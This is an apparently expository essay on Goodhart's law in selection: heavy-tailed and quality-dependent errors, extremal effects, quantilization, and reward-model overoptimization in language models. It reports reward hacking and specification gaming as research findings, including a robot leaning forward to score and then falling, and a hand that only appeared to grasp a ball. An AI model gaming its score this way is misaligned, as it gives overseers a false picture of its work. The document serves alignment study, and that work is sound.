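An error can have a heavy tail simply because some measurements are less precise than others. In Neyman's example from the previous section, the programme knew which trials had an error standard deviation of 1 and which had a standard deviation of 3. Neyman then considers a reader who sees only the published scores.

The reader has to infer the reliability of a trial from its score. A precise trial rarely produces a score of 4, so such a score probably came from a noisy one. Let r be the probability that a trial with score u was precise. Expected quality is then

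r × 0.5u + (1 − r) × 0.1u.

At a score of 2, r is about 50% and expected quality is 0.60. At a score of 4, r is 8% and expected quality is 0.53, because the reader's loss of confidence in the trial outweighs the higher score. Expected quality peaks at 0.64 for a score of about 2.6, falls to 0.52 at about 4.5, and then rises again once the reader is almost sure the trial was noisy, reaching 1 at a score of 10. About 4% of trials score above 4.5, so someone choosing among a few dozen trials could easily pick one whose score falls in this dip.

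Each error here is normal and independent of quality. But a mixture of precise and noisy errors is not log-concave, so the guarantee against dips does not apply. Expected quality recovers at the top only because no trial is noisier than 3. Neyman also tried a more realistic version in which the noise of each trial follows a log-normal distribution, with no upper limit. Expected quality then peaks at 0.57, or about the 72nd percentile, at a score of about 2.8. Above that score it falls and never recovers, because a higher score is mainly evidence of an even noisier trial. Among four interventions picked at random, at least one would probably be better than an intervention with that score.

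Competition can favour variable candidates in the same way. *A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) describes a 1991 model by the organisation theorist James March in which firms differ in both average performance and variability. As the number of competitors grows, the winner is increasingly likely to be the most variable firm, whatever its average. Suppose one firm has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and another has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. The first scores above 1 half the time, compared with 31% of the time for the second. But the second scores above 6 about once in 740 attempts, compared with once in 3.5 million for the first.

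Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu applied this reasoning to cases where early success leads to more success. In their 2012 model, as Liu and Tsay explain it, performance depends on merit and on the strength of a rich-get-richer process that magnifies early luck. Because the strength of this process varies more between people than merit does, the highest performers are mainly those for whom it was strongest, and the people just below them have the highest expected merit. In Denrell's summary, extreme performance indicates strong rich-get-richer dynamics "rather than exceptional skill". Unlike with simple heavy-tailed luck, an extreme result here is evidence about the process that produced it, as an extreme score is in Neyman's trials.

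Liu and Tsay cite an analysis of 8,297 acts in the American singles chart from 1980 to 2008 that fits the prediction. Acts that reached the top 20 averaged no better than 40th to 45th with their next single. Acts that had reached 22nd to 30th had the best predicted next position. The top acts fell further even though a big hit should bring publicity that helps the next single. Chart position measures popularity, so the comparison cannot show which musicians had more talent.

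They also mention a study of earnings in which the highest earners had lower average cognitive ability than people who earned somewhat less. This is also consistent with the model, although cognitive ability is only part of what makes someone good at a job.

Liu and Tsay's study suggests that the dip can occur below the top. In an exploratory survey, they asked academics in management and psychology which papers had the most impact. Among moderately highly cited papers, especially in management, those with more citations could get fewer votes. Liu and Tsay explain this with a model in which this group mixes mediocre papers that had strong early luck with better papers whose early bad luck limited their citations. At the very top, more citations again indicate higher quality. The shape resembles Neyman's curve for two levels of noise, which also dips and recovers.

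### Reading the curve from the scores

The distribution of scores can sometimes reveal where higher scores become worse news, as Cunningham points out. The method uses Tweedie's formula, which applies when a score is the sum of two independent parts and one of them is normal. If quality is the normal part, with a mean of zero, the formula becomes

E[V | U = u] = −Var(V) × slope of ln g(u),

where g is the density of observed scores. Expected quality therefore falls wherever ln g is convex, meaning that the decline in the number of candidates is slowing down in percentage terms.

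Suppose quality has a variance of 1. If the density of scores falls at a rate of 39% per point around one score, the slope of ln g there is −0.5 and expected quality is 0.5. If the density falls at a rate of only 18% per point around a higher score, the slope is −0.2 and expected quality is 0.2, so candidates with the higher score are worse on average. Under the normal model with equal variances, the density at a score of 4 falls at a rate of 86% per point, and expected quality is 2.

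The formula gives exactly the curve that Neyman calculated for the mixture of precise and noisy trials, without estimating how noisy each trial was. It is hardest to use for the top candidates, where a selector most needs it, because there are few of them from which to estimate the slope.

It also requires knowing which part is normal. If the error is normal and quality has the heavy tail, the same slow decline in the number of candidates is a good sign, because the high scores then come mostly from quality. We cannot distinguish these two cases using the scores alone. Knowing how the measurement works can help, as in Cunningham's example of an online experiment. An estimated effect of 2%, with a margin of error of 1%, is persuasive, but an estimated effect of 50% with the same margin suggests that someone set up the experiment wrongly. Sampling noise is close to normal, real effects have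 heavier tails, and mistakes in running an experiment have heavier tails still.

### When the error depends on quality

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, objected that Thomas and Kwa's independence assumption is implausible in the cases that matter most. People usually choose a proxy because it works in familiar situations, and it may fail completely in others. Smiling faces normally indicate happy people, but not in a world full of lifelike models of human faces. An expert who judges ordinary research proposals well may misjudge one written to manipulate the reader. Another reader doubted that the difference between score and quality would be independent of quality in any realistic situation.

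Thomas and Kwa agreed that independence is a strong assumption. They chose it to study the regressional effect, and because earlier work had already shown how a proxy can do harm when it conflicts with the goal. They thought the extremal effect was more important overall, but found it more interesting that selection could fail even without such a conflict. With Adrià Garriga-Alonso, they later extended the theory and tested it on reward models.

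This reply supports the warning better than the reassurance. The heavy-tail theorem shows that a heavy-tailed error makes selection useless even when it is independent. A selector who relies on the light-tail theorem needs the error to be independent, and Kwa found an example of what can happen when it isn't.

In Kwa's example, quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Candidates with a quality between −1 and 1 have a normally distributed error with a variance of 4, and the rest have no error. At every level of quality, the error averages zero and has light tails. The table compares this case with one in which every candidate's error has the same normal distribution.

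| Score | Expected quality, error only between −1 and 1 | Expected quality, same error for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 2.00 |
| 20 | 0.77 | 4.00 |

Measuring the best candidates perfectly makes hard selection worse. If their scores also had errors, some candidates with a quality of 2 or 3 would score much higher and compete with the lucky ordinary candidates. Because their scores have no error, they need a quality of 4 to score 4, and candidates that good are so rare that more than 99% of those with that score are ordinary ones. About 2% of all candidates score 4 or more, so the problem arises even at scores that are not extremely high.

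In the limit, expected quality approaches 1, rather than returning to zero as Kwa thought, because an ordinary candidate near the top of the noisy range needs slightly less luck than the others. Extreme selection still helps, but never by more than one standard deviation. If only candidates with a quality between −2 and −1 had the noisy error, expected quality would approach −1, which is worse than picking at random.

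El-Mhamdi and Hoang showed that selection can do unlimited harm when the error depends on quality. In their example, quality is never above zero, and candidates become exponentially rarer as quality falls. The error has a mean of zero and the same variance at every level of quality, so a selector who checked only those two measures would find no difference between good and bad candidates. But the error's tail is slightly heavier for worse candidates. The exponent of its density falls from 5 for the best candidates towards 4 for the worst. As selection gets stricter, the average quality of the selected candidates falls without limit.

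Dependence does not always cause trouble. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* considers quality and error that are jointly normal but correlated. With both means at zero, expected quality is the score multiplied by

(Var(V) + Cov(V, X)) / (Var(V) + Var(X) + 2Cov(V, X)).

If quality has a variance of 1 and the error has a variance of 0.5, this multiplier is 0.67 when they are independent. It falls to 0.6 if their covariance is 0.5, and rises to 1 if their covariance is −0.5, because the best candidates then tend to have unfavourable errors that hide some of their quality. The paper assumes that quality varies more than error, which is stricter than necessary because expected quality rises with the score whenever quality and score are positively correlated.

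The paper's second case combines dependence with a heavy tail. Quality is exponential with a mean of 1, and large errors tend to go with low quality. As the cutoff rises, average quality falls towards zero, the lowest possible value. The paper finds that it falls faster when the error has a lighter tail. This is because fewer candidates then pass a given cutoff, so the selection is stricter. If selectors keep the same small fraction of candidates instead, the tail makes no difference in the limit, and average quality is roughly equal to the fraction kept. For example, keeping the top thousandth gives an average quality of about 0.001.

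In a simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, an algorithm recommends content to a user whose tastes gradually shift towards whatever they have already seen. The designers score each version of the algorithm by estimated user satisfaction, and dependence arises because they underestimate how quickly tastes shift. Across 100,000 versions, the score has a correlation of 0.8 with true satisfaction. The best version has a true satisfaction of 56,539. The version with the highest score has an estimated satisfaction of 61,099 but a true satisfaction of only 986.

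## When extreme scores come from a different kind of candidate

Hard selection can also fail when a score works well on ordinary candidates, which is called the extremal effect. The highest scorers may be a different kind of candidate, for whom a high score is a bad sign. Or limits on what is possible may prevent any candidate from having both an extreme score and high quality. In both cases, a selector who learned what scores mean from ordinary candidates will misjudge the top ones.

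### Simple models and changes of regime

Manheim and Garrabrant divide the extremal effect into model insufficiency and change in regime. Under model insufficiency, one relationship between score and quality holds everywhere, but the selector uses a simplified version that is accurate only in the usual range. With U for the score and V for quality, their formula is

U = V(s) + V′(s),

where s describes the candidate and V′(s) is the error that the simplification causes. Their example is a machine learning model that leaves out the higher-order terms of a polynomial because those terms are small in the available data.

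Suppose quality is d − 0.02d³, where d is some measurable trait. A selector who has seen only values of d between −1 and 1 uses d itself as the score. In that range, the score is off by at most 0.02. But quality peaks at 2.72 when the score is about 4.1, returns to zero at about 7.1 and falls to −2.24 at 8. The selector could discover the cubic term by studying ordinary candidates, since the same formula applies to them. But if each measurement of quality had a random error with a standard deviation of 1, the selector would need roughly 440,000 measurements to distinguish the term from zero at two standard errors.

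Under a change in regime, the relationship itself differs beyond some score a:

V = U + x if U ≤ a, and V = U + y if U > a.

If x is 0, y is −5 and a is 10, a score of 10 means a quality of 10, but a score of 11 means a quality of only 6. The selector would have to find a candidate scoring above 15 to do better than 10. No amount of data on candidates scoring below 10 would reveal y.

Manheim and Garrabrant give one example in which the instrument fails and another in which the relationship itself changes. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for, so its highest readings go with more damage than the usual relationship between readings and damage predicts. In the other example, the relationship between height and wind speed changes above the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest part of the atmosphere, where the ground affects the wind. Even someone who had learned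 the relationship perfectly within that layer would be wrong above it.

### Limits on what is possible

Garrabrant's example of a normal population inside a circular boundary shows how such limits cause trouble. Suppose score and quality both have a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.71, and the circle is centred on the average with a radius of 4. The circle removes only about one candidate in 400 and lowers the correlation to 0.70.

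| Score | Expected quality without the circle | Highest quality the circle allows | Expected quality with the circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 3.87 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 3.46 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 2.12 | 2.65 | 1.84 |
| 3.5 | 2.47 | 1.94 | 1.53 |
| 3.9 | 2.76 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 2.83 | 0 | 0 |

At a score of u, quality cannot exceed √(16 − u²). This ceiling hardly matters at a score of 2, but by 3.5 it is below the quality the trend predicts. About one candidate in 1,500 scores above 3, one in 50,000 above 3.5 and one in 1.3 million above 3.75. Someone who picks the best of a few hundred candidates therefore gets a better winner each time the pool grows, and sees no sign that quality will later decline. As the pool grows without limit, the winner's score approaches 4 and its quality approaches zero, the average for all candidates.

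Limited resources can create a similar boundary. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a robot that gradually changes the world to raise a score, which includes only some of the attributes valued by the person it works for. In the paper's example, the designers of a content recommendation system care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True quality is the sum of all four, but the score includes only revenue and engagement. Users have limited attention, which the model represents by requiring the squares of the four attributes to add up to no more than 100.

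Suppose revenue and engagement both start at 1, while diversity and well-being start at 7. The score is then 2 and the quality 16. As the system shifts attention towards revenue and engagement, quality rises, reaching 20 when all four attributes equal 5. If the system continues until diversity and well-being reach zero, revenue and engagement each reach 7.07. The score has then risen to 14.1, but quality has fallen to 14.1, below its starting value.

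Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process settles at a final state, every attribute missing from the score ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it further and use the freed resources to raise the score. This is not necessarily harmful if the minimum is tolerable. In the example, quality falls by less than 2 because attributes cannot go below zero.

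Their main theorem gives conditions under which quality ends up below any chosen level. Changing the world too far in any direction must be impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Consider all possible states at least as good as the chosen level. The first condition ensures that one of these states has the highest score. The robot can beat that score by sacrificing an omitted attribute, but any state with a higher score must be worse than the chosen level. The same happens with a gentler or cleverer search algorithm if it eventually maximises the same score.

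The first condition usually holds when returns diminish, meaning that each extra unit of an attribute adds less value for the resources it uses. In the example, an attribute at level s adds 1/(2s) of quality per unit of the constraint. At the start, this is 0.5 for revenue and 0.07 for well-being, so shifting attention to revenue raises quality. Once all four attributes are at 5, each adds 0.1, and further shifts lower quality.

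This suggests changing the score as the world changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the person regularly updates the score to include the attributes that currently add the most to quality, quality improves until those attributes no longer add noticeably more than the others, provided the robot doesn't waste resources or move too fast between updates. Another remedy is to stop the robot from changing the omitted attributes at all. But someone who left an attribute out because they hadn't thought of it, or couldn't measure it, will struggle to protect it.

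### One impostor in a hundred

The extremal effect can come from a boundary, which affects every candidate near it, or from a small group with misleading scores, like the misfits in the introductory example. Suppose 99% of candidates are ordinary, with quality and error that are independent and normal, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The other 1% are impostors, whose quality is always −3. Their scores are normal with mean 3 and variance 2, the same variance as ordinary candidates' scores.

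| Candidates kept | Share of all candidates | Average quality | Impostors among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | −0.03 | 1% |
| Score above 1 | 24.7% | 0.77 | 4% |
| Score above 2 | 8.5% | 0.94 | 9% |
| Score above 3 | 2.2% | 0.66 | 23% |
| Score above 4 | 0.5% | −0.44 | 51% |
| Score above 5 | 0.1% | −1.84 | 80% |

No score here has a heavy tail. Impostors take over because their scores are centred higher. At a score of u, the ratio of impostors to ordinary candidates is

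(0.01 / 0.99) × exp((6u − 9) / 4),

so each extra point of score multiplies it by about 4.5. Meanwhile, an extra point raises the expected quality of an ordinary candidate by only half a point. The regression curve peaks at about 1.1, near a score of 3. It falls below zero between 4 and 5, and eventually approaches −3.

Even with unlimited data on ordinary candidates, a selector could not tell whether the population also contains impostors or prodigies. Among ordinary candidates, the correlation between score and quality is 0.71 whether or not impostors exist, and it would be the same if the other 1% were prodigies with a quality of +3. Candidates scoring above 5 would then have an average quality of 2.93 instead of −1.84.

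Measuring the correlation across the whole population does little to reveal the impostors. The correlation is 0.60, which a slightly noisier test could also produce. A selector who assumed a jointly normal population with the same correlation, means and standard deviations would expect the top 0.1% by score to have an average quality of about 2.07. A random sample of 100 candidates also has a 37% chance of including no impostors. Measuring the quality of top scorers directly is much more informative. If the selector examines ten candidates who scored above 4, the chance that none is an impostor is less than one in 1,000.

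### What a correlation can guarantee

Designers of AI systems often face this problem because they choose a score with familiar behaviour in mind. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) reflect this in their definition of reward hacking, in which an AI system earns a high score while serving its designers' purpose badly. Under their definition, the score must correlate with true quality under a base policy, meaning some existing way of behaving, and optimising the score must then give lower true quality than the base policy did. For example, average vehicle speed is a reasonable measure of traffic flow under normal human driving, where higher speeds go with shorter commutes. Laidlaw and colleagues found that the correlation broke down under optimisation, and quality fell below that of the base policy, in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and blood glucose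 control, and in language model training.

They also prove a lower bound on true quality for systems that stay close enough to the base policy. A similar argument works for keeping the top fraction q of a pool. Measure score and quality in standard deviations from their means, and write the score as ρ times quality plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with quality. If the kept group has an average score of m, its average quality is at least

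(m − √((1 − ρ²)(1/q − 1))) / ρ.

The square root is the most that the remainder can contribute to the group's average score. This worst case occurs when the remainder is concentrated in exactly the candidates that the selector keeps. When scores are normal, the square root grows faster than m as q shrinks, so stricter selection requires a higher correlation.

| Group kept, by score | Correlation needed to guarantee above-average quality |
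|---|---|
| Top half | 0.60 |
| Top tenth | 0.81 |
| Top hundredth | 0.96 |
| Top thousandth | 0.994 |

These are worst cases, and most populations will do much better. But if a selector knows only that scores are normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.9 with quality, the top 1% of scorers could still be worse than average. To rule this out, the selector needs to know something about the top scorers themselves or about how quality and error combine.

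### Sampling from the top fraction

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilization as a way to limit the damage without knowing which candidates are harmful. A quantilizer picks at random from the top-scoring fraction q of some base distribution instead of taking the highest scorer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which summarises the proposal, suggests that the base distribution be the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. The quantilizer is then a compromise between imitating people and maximising the score.

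Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out the step behind Taylor's guarantee. If D(a) is the chance of drawing candidate a from the base distribution, the chance Q(a) that the quantilizer picks it satisfies

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q.

This is because the quantilizer either discards a candidate or multiplies its original probability by at most 1/q. Now let h(a) be the harm that candidate a would do, which must never be negative. Multiplying both sides by h(a) and adding up over all candidates gives

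expected harm under quantilization ≤ expected harm under unselected sampling / q.

Picking from the top 10% therefore causes at most ten times the expected harm of picking at random, and picking from the top 1% causes at most a hundred times. The selector doesn't need to know what the harm is or how it relates to the score.

If each impostor in the impostor example counts as one unit of harm, the average harm under unselected sampling is 0.01. With a cutoff of 2, the quantilizer keeps 8.5% of candidates. The upper bound on the share of impostors among them is 11.7%, and the true share is 8.9%. With a cutoff of 3, the bound is 45.9% and the true share is 23.0%. With a cutoff of 4, the quantilizer keeps less than 1% of candidates, so the bound exceeds 100% and provides no guarantee. A selector who trusted that at most 1% of candidates were impostors and accepted a 10% chance of picking one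 would set q at 0.1. The average quality of the pick would then be 0.93, close to the best any cutoff can achieve.

The bound is much weaker against ordinary noise. Suppose harm is the amount by which a score overstates a candidate's quality. This averages 0.45 across the whole population, mostly because of ordinary errors. With a cutoff of 2, the bound therefore allows an average overstatement of 5.3 among the candidates kept. Their average score is 2.7, so the bound guarantees only that their average quality is above −2.6, while the actual average is 0.94. Quantilization is most useful against harms that are severe but rare in the base distribution.

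Taking the top scorer from a small pool offers similar protection. A candidate can win only if it is among the n drawn, so under best-of-n each candidate is at most n times as likely to be chosen as in a single random draw. Best-of-10 therefore has the same bound on harm as picking at random from the top tenth. Taylor showed that the quantilizer makes better use of this limit, because it gives the highest scorers as much probability as the limit allows. Among ordinary candidates only, a random pick from the top tenth has an expected quality of 1.24, compared with 1.09 for best-of-10.

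If there are no impostors, the best of 1,000 ordinary candidates has an expected quality of 2.29, nearly twice what the quantilizer gets with q at 0.1. The same quantilizer has no guarantee when impostors make up 10% of the base distribution. Anyone using a quantilizer therefore needs good reason to think the base distribution is safe, and an estimate of how rare the harm is to choose q.

The guarantee also weakens over repeated decisions, and MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If a system picks from the top tenth at each of ten steps, it can make a particular sequence of actions up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the base distribution. A sequence that people would almost never carry out could then become likely.

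Carey examines what happens when the score leaves out benefits as well as harms. A weaker form of the guarantee still holds if the omitted benefits are limited in size. If they are not, rare large benefits can cancel out rare large harms in the base distribution, making its average look safe. Selection may then keep the harmful candidates and discard the beneficial ones. If omitted harms and benefits are both unlimited, only imitating the base distribution has any guarantee. If only the harms are limited, either imitation or full optimisation has a better guarantee than quantilization.

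Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated games, using people's recorded play as the base distribution. In one game, the score rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, but the true aim was to move forward without falling over. An agent trained to maximise the score leaned forward and fell. In all three games, the maximising agents scored highly but performed badly at the true aim, and the quantilizers performed better. The results were mixed when quantilizers were compared with plain imitation of the recorded play. The strictest quantilizer clearly beat imitation in the hopping game, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two.

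One of those two was a pinball game, the only game for which the theory offered a guarantee. Carey's quantilizers were neural networks trained on a limited number of recordings, so they only approximated the rule that the theorem covers. The guarantee also concerns the worst case, so it doesn't imply that a quantilizer will beat imitation in a particular game.

### Some optimisation but not too much

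Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that a highly capable AI system pursuing any fixed score based on outcomes will tend to cause a catastrophe, but that limited optimisation can be beneficial. In their model, a designer specifies the score without knowing how the system's environment works. The system then learns everything about the environment and picks the plan with the highest expected score.

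Marklund and colleagues call an outcome catastrophic if its value is below some threshold between the value of acting at random and the value of maximising a randomly chosen score. A robot that acts at random will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but leaves the world as it was. A superintelligent robot that maximises a randomly chosen score may rearrange the world into something with almost no value. They assume that the value of the second case is close to zero and the value of the first is much higher.

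Their main theorem gives the least information about the designer's preferences that the score must contain to keep expected value above the threshold:

information ≥ (1 / p) × KL(threshold, ε).

Here p measures how likely it is that a capable system could bring about the most attainable outcome. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different two probability distributions are. In this case it compares two weighted coins, one that lands heads with probability equal to the threshold and the other with probability ε. The small number ε is the average value of maximising a random score, plus half its standard deviation.

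The factor 1/p arises because any one good outcome may turn out to be impossible, so the score must rank enough other outcomes well for the system to have a good one to fall back on. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the designer needs about a million good options.

The required information can still be modest. With a threshold of 0.5, an ε of 0.01 and a p of one in a million, it is about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes. Marklund and colleagues suggest that for an AI system that maintains a company's software, specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, and the score might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But the theorem is about the information needed to find some good outcome, which can be much less than the information needed to describe one fully. Their conclusion therefore depends on good outcomes being extraordinarily rare among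 all possible outcomes.

It also assumes that the value of one outcome carries no information about the value of any other. Designers rely on such information whenever they train a system on examples and expect it to handle similar cases. A second theorem allows outcomes within a group to have the same value, but still assumes that the groups are independent. Marklund and colleagues argue that this may not help much, because similar outcomes may all be unattainable. They leave other forms of generalisation to future work.

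The model also has a fixed score and a system that explicitly maximises it. Marklund and colleagues say their results apply to any objective that current industrial methods produce, but they acknowledge that companies often stop training early and deploy systems that no longer explicitly maximise a score. They leave open when such systems are safe, and whether continually updating the score would prevent catastrophe.

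Their positive result, Goldilocks' Law, concerns a system that starts from a safe set of plans and is penalized for moving away from it. The system multiplies the probability of each plan by exp(λ × expected score), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. At λ = 0, it picks at random from the safe set, and as λ grows, it concentrates on the plan with the highest score. They prove that even if the score contains very little information about the designer's preferences, some score and some λ above zero do better than the starting point. The only condition is that some of the starting plans may turn out to be better than others.

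This result is weaker than it may sound. When λ is close to zero, quality changes at a rate equal to the covariance between score and quality in the starting set, so any positively correlated score helps at first. The theorem doesn't give the size of the gain or a way to find the right λ.

In the impostor example, weighting candidates by exp(λ × score) raises average quality from −0.03 to 0.42 at λ = 0.75. Quality then falls to −0.64 at λ = 1.5 and −2.01 at λ = 2. Picking at random from candidates who score above 2 gives an average quality of 0.94, more than twice the result for the best λ. Exponential weights keep growing with the score, so impostors get the largest weights, whereas a quantilizer gives everyone above its cutoff equal weight.

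## Picking a language model's best answer with a learned score

Picking a language model's best answer with a learned score usually improves the answers, but sometimes the gain peaks and then shrinks as the number of answers grows. In this method, called best-of-n, the language model writes n answers to a prompt and the user gets the one with the highest score. The score comes from a reward model, which developers train on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. Researchers can accurately measure how the gain changes with n because they choose n and, on tasks such as mathematics and programming, can check whether the chosen answer is right.

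### Measuring selection strength

Researchers usually express selection strength as the KL divergence between selected and unselected output. If P(y) is the chance that selection returns answer y, and Q(y) is the chance that the model gives that answer without selection, then

KL = Σ P(y) × ln(P(y) / Q(y)).

The KL divergence is zero if selection changes nothing. If selection always returns one particular answer that the model would otherwise give once in 1,000 attempts, the divergence is ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms).

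For best-of-n, the KL divergence depends only on n, as long as no two answers have the same score. Let u be the share of the model's possible answers that score lower than a given answer. All values of u between 0 and 1 are equally likely for an unselected answer, but for the winner u has density n × uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is therefore the winner's average of ln(n × uⁿ⁻¹). Since ln u averages −1/n for the winner, this comes to

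KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Even n = 1,000 gives only 5.9 nats. The next table applies the formula to the earlier example in which quality and error are independent and normal, each with a standard deviation of 1.

| Answers drawn (n) | KL (nats) | √KL | Winner's expected quality | Quality divided by √KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 1.09 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.77 | 0.93 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 2.29 | 0.94 |
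| 10,000 | 8.21 | 2.87 | 2.72 | 0.95 |

The last column barely changes, so a plot of quality against √KL is almost a straight line. The winner's score follows a line twice as steep, and the gap between the two lines is the regressional shortfall. If the quality line bends downwards, normally distributed error cannot be the whole explanation.

### A gain that peaks and declines

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), a paper from OpenAI, looked for such a bend. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its score as true quality. The gold model judged 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these judgements. They then selected answers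 with the smaller models and scored those answers with the gold model.

They also tested reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. With d = √KL, they found that these curves fitted the gold score, measured from its average without selection:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × ln d).

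The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. A larger β means an earlier decline, and β was smaller for larger reward models. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Under the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Past the peak, the score falls slowly as more answers are drawn. If the peak is at 5 nats, which takes about 400 answers, picking the best of 60,000 still keeps 83% of the peak gain, and the gain would not disappear until about 1.3 billion answers.

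Reinforcement learning can reach large KL divergences much more easily than best-of-n, because each training step starts from the model changed by the previous steps. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to achieve a given improvement, and also far more before the decline began. The same number of nats therefore does not mean the same selection strength under both methods.

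Gao and colleagues attribute the gap between the initial slopes of the reward model's score and the gold score to the regressional effect. They attribute the gold score's later decline mostly to the extremal effect. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model could learn to always prefer longer answers, even past the length where extra words stop helping.

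The gold score clearly declines, but the cause is less certain. Gao and colleagues ruled out independent normal error as the cause, but acknowledged that error with a different distribution could produce a decline. They calculated that if developers collected new judgements and retrained the reward model k times during reinforcement learning, the final gold score would rise by β × d × ln k. Retraining would reduce the decline but leave the regressional shortfall unchanged. They did not test this prediction, which assumes that α and β stay the same in every round.

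The gold model also limits what the experiment can show. An answer that both reward models score too highly counts as an improvement. Gao and colleagues warn that reward models' errors may be substantially correlated, so the experiment may understate the decline that people would see. The experiment also leaves out errors in human judgement, such as people approving a robot hand that only appeared to grasp a ball.

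A language model's answers can get worse with further training even without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on people's choices between answers. They used GPT-4 to judge how often the trained model's answers beat reference answers. Gao's reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. A quadratic curve in √KL fitted about as well as Gao's formula. Both of these curves rise and then fall, and that shape matters more than the particular formula.

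### How training data limit the gain

More human judgements let a selector benefit from a larger n, but with strongly diminishing returns. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, but they could not find a simple formula for the effect of additional data.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They assume that the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If people make M comparisons and a fraction p of all possible answers is relevant to a given prompt, the expected gain in quality is at most

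σ × √(2 × min{KL, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The KL part limits even a perfect selector. At 5.9 nats the limit is 3.44σ, just above the 3.24σ that best-of-1,000 would achieve with a perfectly accurate score. The other part comes from the data, because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and an answer that nobody has compared is only average in expectation. The selector can therefore do no better than pick the best relevant answer that someone has compared.

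To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. They measured best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 answers for each. The gain at the best value of n rose roughly in line with √ln M. For the smallest reward model, √ln M explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M. However, ln M did almost as well, at 99.0%, and √ln M rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 across the full range of data.

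The theory assumes that comparisons reveal nothing about answers outside the data, which is stricter than practice because real reward models generalise to new answers. Once KL exceeds ln(1 + 2pM), more selection cannot raise the theory's limit, so the limit describes a plateau in quality but not a decline, which must have another cause. Both this experiment and Gao's use another model's judgement as the measure of quality.

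### Why a limit on KL can fail

Developers who use reinforcement learning often subtract a penalty proportional to the language model's KL divergence from the original model, hoping to keep it close to the outputs on which the reward model is reliable. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this can fail if the score has a heavy tail. In that case, a model can reach any average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

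A model can raise its average score a lot with little KL by very rarely producing outputs with enormous scores. Suppose the chance of a score above t is t⁻³, so that one output in a billion scores above 1,000. A model that gives such outputs 1% of the time raises its average score by about 15, with a KL of only 0.15 nats, less than that of best-of-2. If it instead gives outputs scoring above a million once in 100,000 times, the average score rises by the same amount, but the KL falls to 0.0003 nats because almost all of its outputs are the same as before. If quality has a light tail, average quality must approach its original level as the KL approaches zero, whether or not error is independent of quality.

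This trick does not work when scores have light tails. If the chance of a score above t falls as e⁻ᵗ, raising the average by 10 in this way requires a KL divergence of about 10 nats, however extreme the outputs are. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if quality and error are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises average quality without limit.

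To see which case applied in practice, they examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter model called Starling. They used both models to score 30,000 random strings of tokens (words or pieces of words), and used Starling to score 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model. Starling's scores on the chat model's texts looked approximately normal, as did the smaller model's scores on random strings. Starling's scores on random strings were ambiguous.

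Sampling rarely finds the most extreme outputs, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for token strings that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chat model. But the chat model was very unlikely to produce that string, so using it 1% of the time would mean a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the chat model, and would raise the average score by only about 0.02. Best-of-n could draw about 1.7 million answers with the same KL divergence.

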